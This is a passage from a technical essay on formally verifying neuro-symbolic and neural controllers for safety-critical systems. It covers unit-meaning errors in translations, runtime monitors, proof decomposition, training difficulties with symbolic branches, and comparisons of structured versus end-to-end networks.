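- Translations from one representation to another, such as from detections to logical facts, have to keep the information that safety depends on.

A check of the data format can miss an error in what a number means. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian 12 meters ahead, measured from a camera 2 meters behind the front bumper. If the braking rule uses that number as the distance from the bumper, it treats a 10-meter gap as 12 meters. The check would miss this mistake because the number has the right format and unit.

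Foundation models could also help write specifications, monitors and programs, but an independent checker would have to approve the results. Mathematicians already use Lean this way to check proofs that language models write.

The agenda is a proposal, although several of its parts exist, including Simplex controllers and neuro-symbolic behavior trees. Zheng and colleagues still list verified planning with foundation models as an open problem. A model kept out of direct control can still influence what the system does. If the model leaves a pedestrian out of the world model, the planner may choose a path through the pedestrian's position, and a monitor that relies on the same world model will allow it. Having components report "unknown" would help only if something detects the failure.

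### Does the structure make a proof easier?

Symbolic structure provides natural places to divide a proof. For the racing car, a hundred track segments in a row need no more proof than one of each kind. A person can also read the entry regions and judge whether they make sense. If engineers replace one steering network, they can keep the same regions as long as the new controller still satisfies the contracts. They would have to verify the new network in every segment where it might run, even by mistake.

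Symbolic structure also adds work. Imprecise switching times meant that verifying the turns took about 175 times as much computation, and every additional mode, memory variable or interface is another possible source of faults.

Symbolic structure can also make training harder, as *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows with a short program. The program takes an input x between −5 and 5, and a network computes y from x. If y is at most 1, the program sets z = x + 10, and otherwise it sets z = x − 5. The program is safe if z never exceeds 1. The first branch always gives a z of at least 5, which is unsafe, and the second gives a z of at most 0, so the network has to output more than 1 for every x.

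Training adjusts weights by measuring how a small change affects the error. But as long as y stays below 1, changing it has no effect on z or the error, so training has no signal to increase y. An established method for training safe networks failed on this program. Yang and Chaudhuri solved the problem by sampling the branches and training the network to make the unsafe one less likely. The branch is much easier for a verifier to handle, because it only has to check the contract y > 1.

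Some useful ways of dividing a proof don't depend on symbolic rules in the controller. In Teuber and colleagues' cruise control, a single network sets the acceleration, and the proof is divided between the network and the plant. This division relies on knowledge of the car's equations of motion, which would be just as useful for an end-to-end network that receives the same measurements. Researchers can even divide the proof about a single network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* presents CoVeNN, which saves memory by replacing one large verification problem with a series of smaller ones. CoVeNN has to search for suitable assumptions, whereas engineers can often choose the assumptions between named components themselves.

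Neither Ivanov and colleagues nor Teuber and colleagues verified a structured controller and an end-to-end network on the same task, which would directly test whether structure makes verification easier. The nearest comparison comes from Ivanov and colleagues, who tried to train single networks to drive the racing car around a whole track. They tried three network sizes for the version with LiDAR, up to 256 neurons per layer, and three for the version that knows its position. None completed a lap safely, although the controller made of separate networks did. They acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked. Because there was no successful single network to verify, the experiment provides no evidence about which design is easier to prove safe.

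ACAS Xu would be a good candidate for such a test. Julian and colleagues trained both a single large network and the 45 small ones to imitate the same table. Bak and Tran analyzed only small networks from the divided design, as did Serbinowska and colleagues. Checking both designs for collisions, with the same aircraft model and time limit, would show whether the smaller networks save more work than the switching adds.
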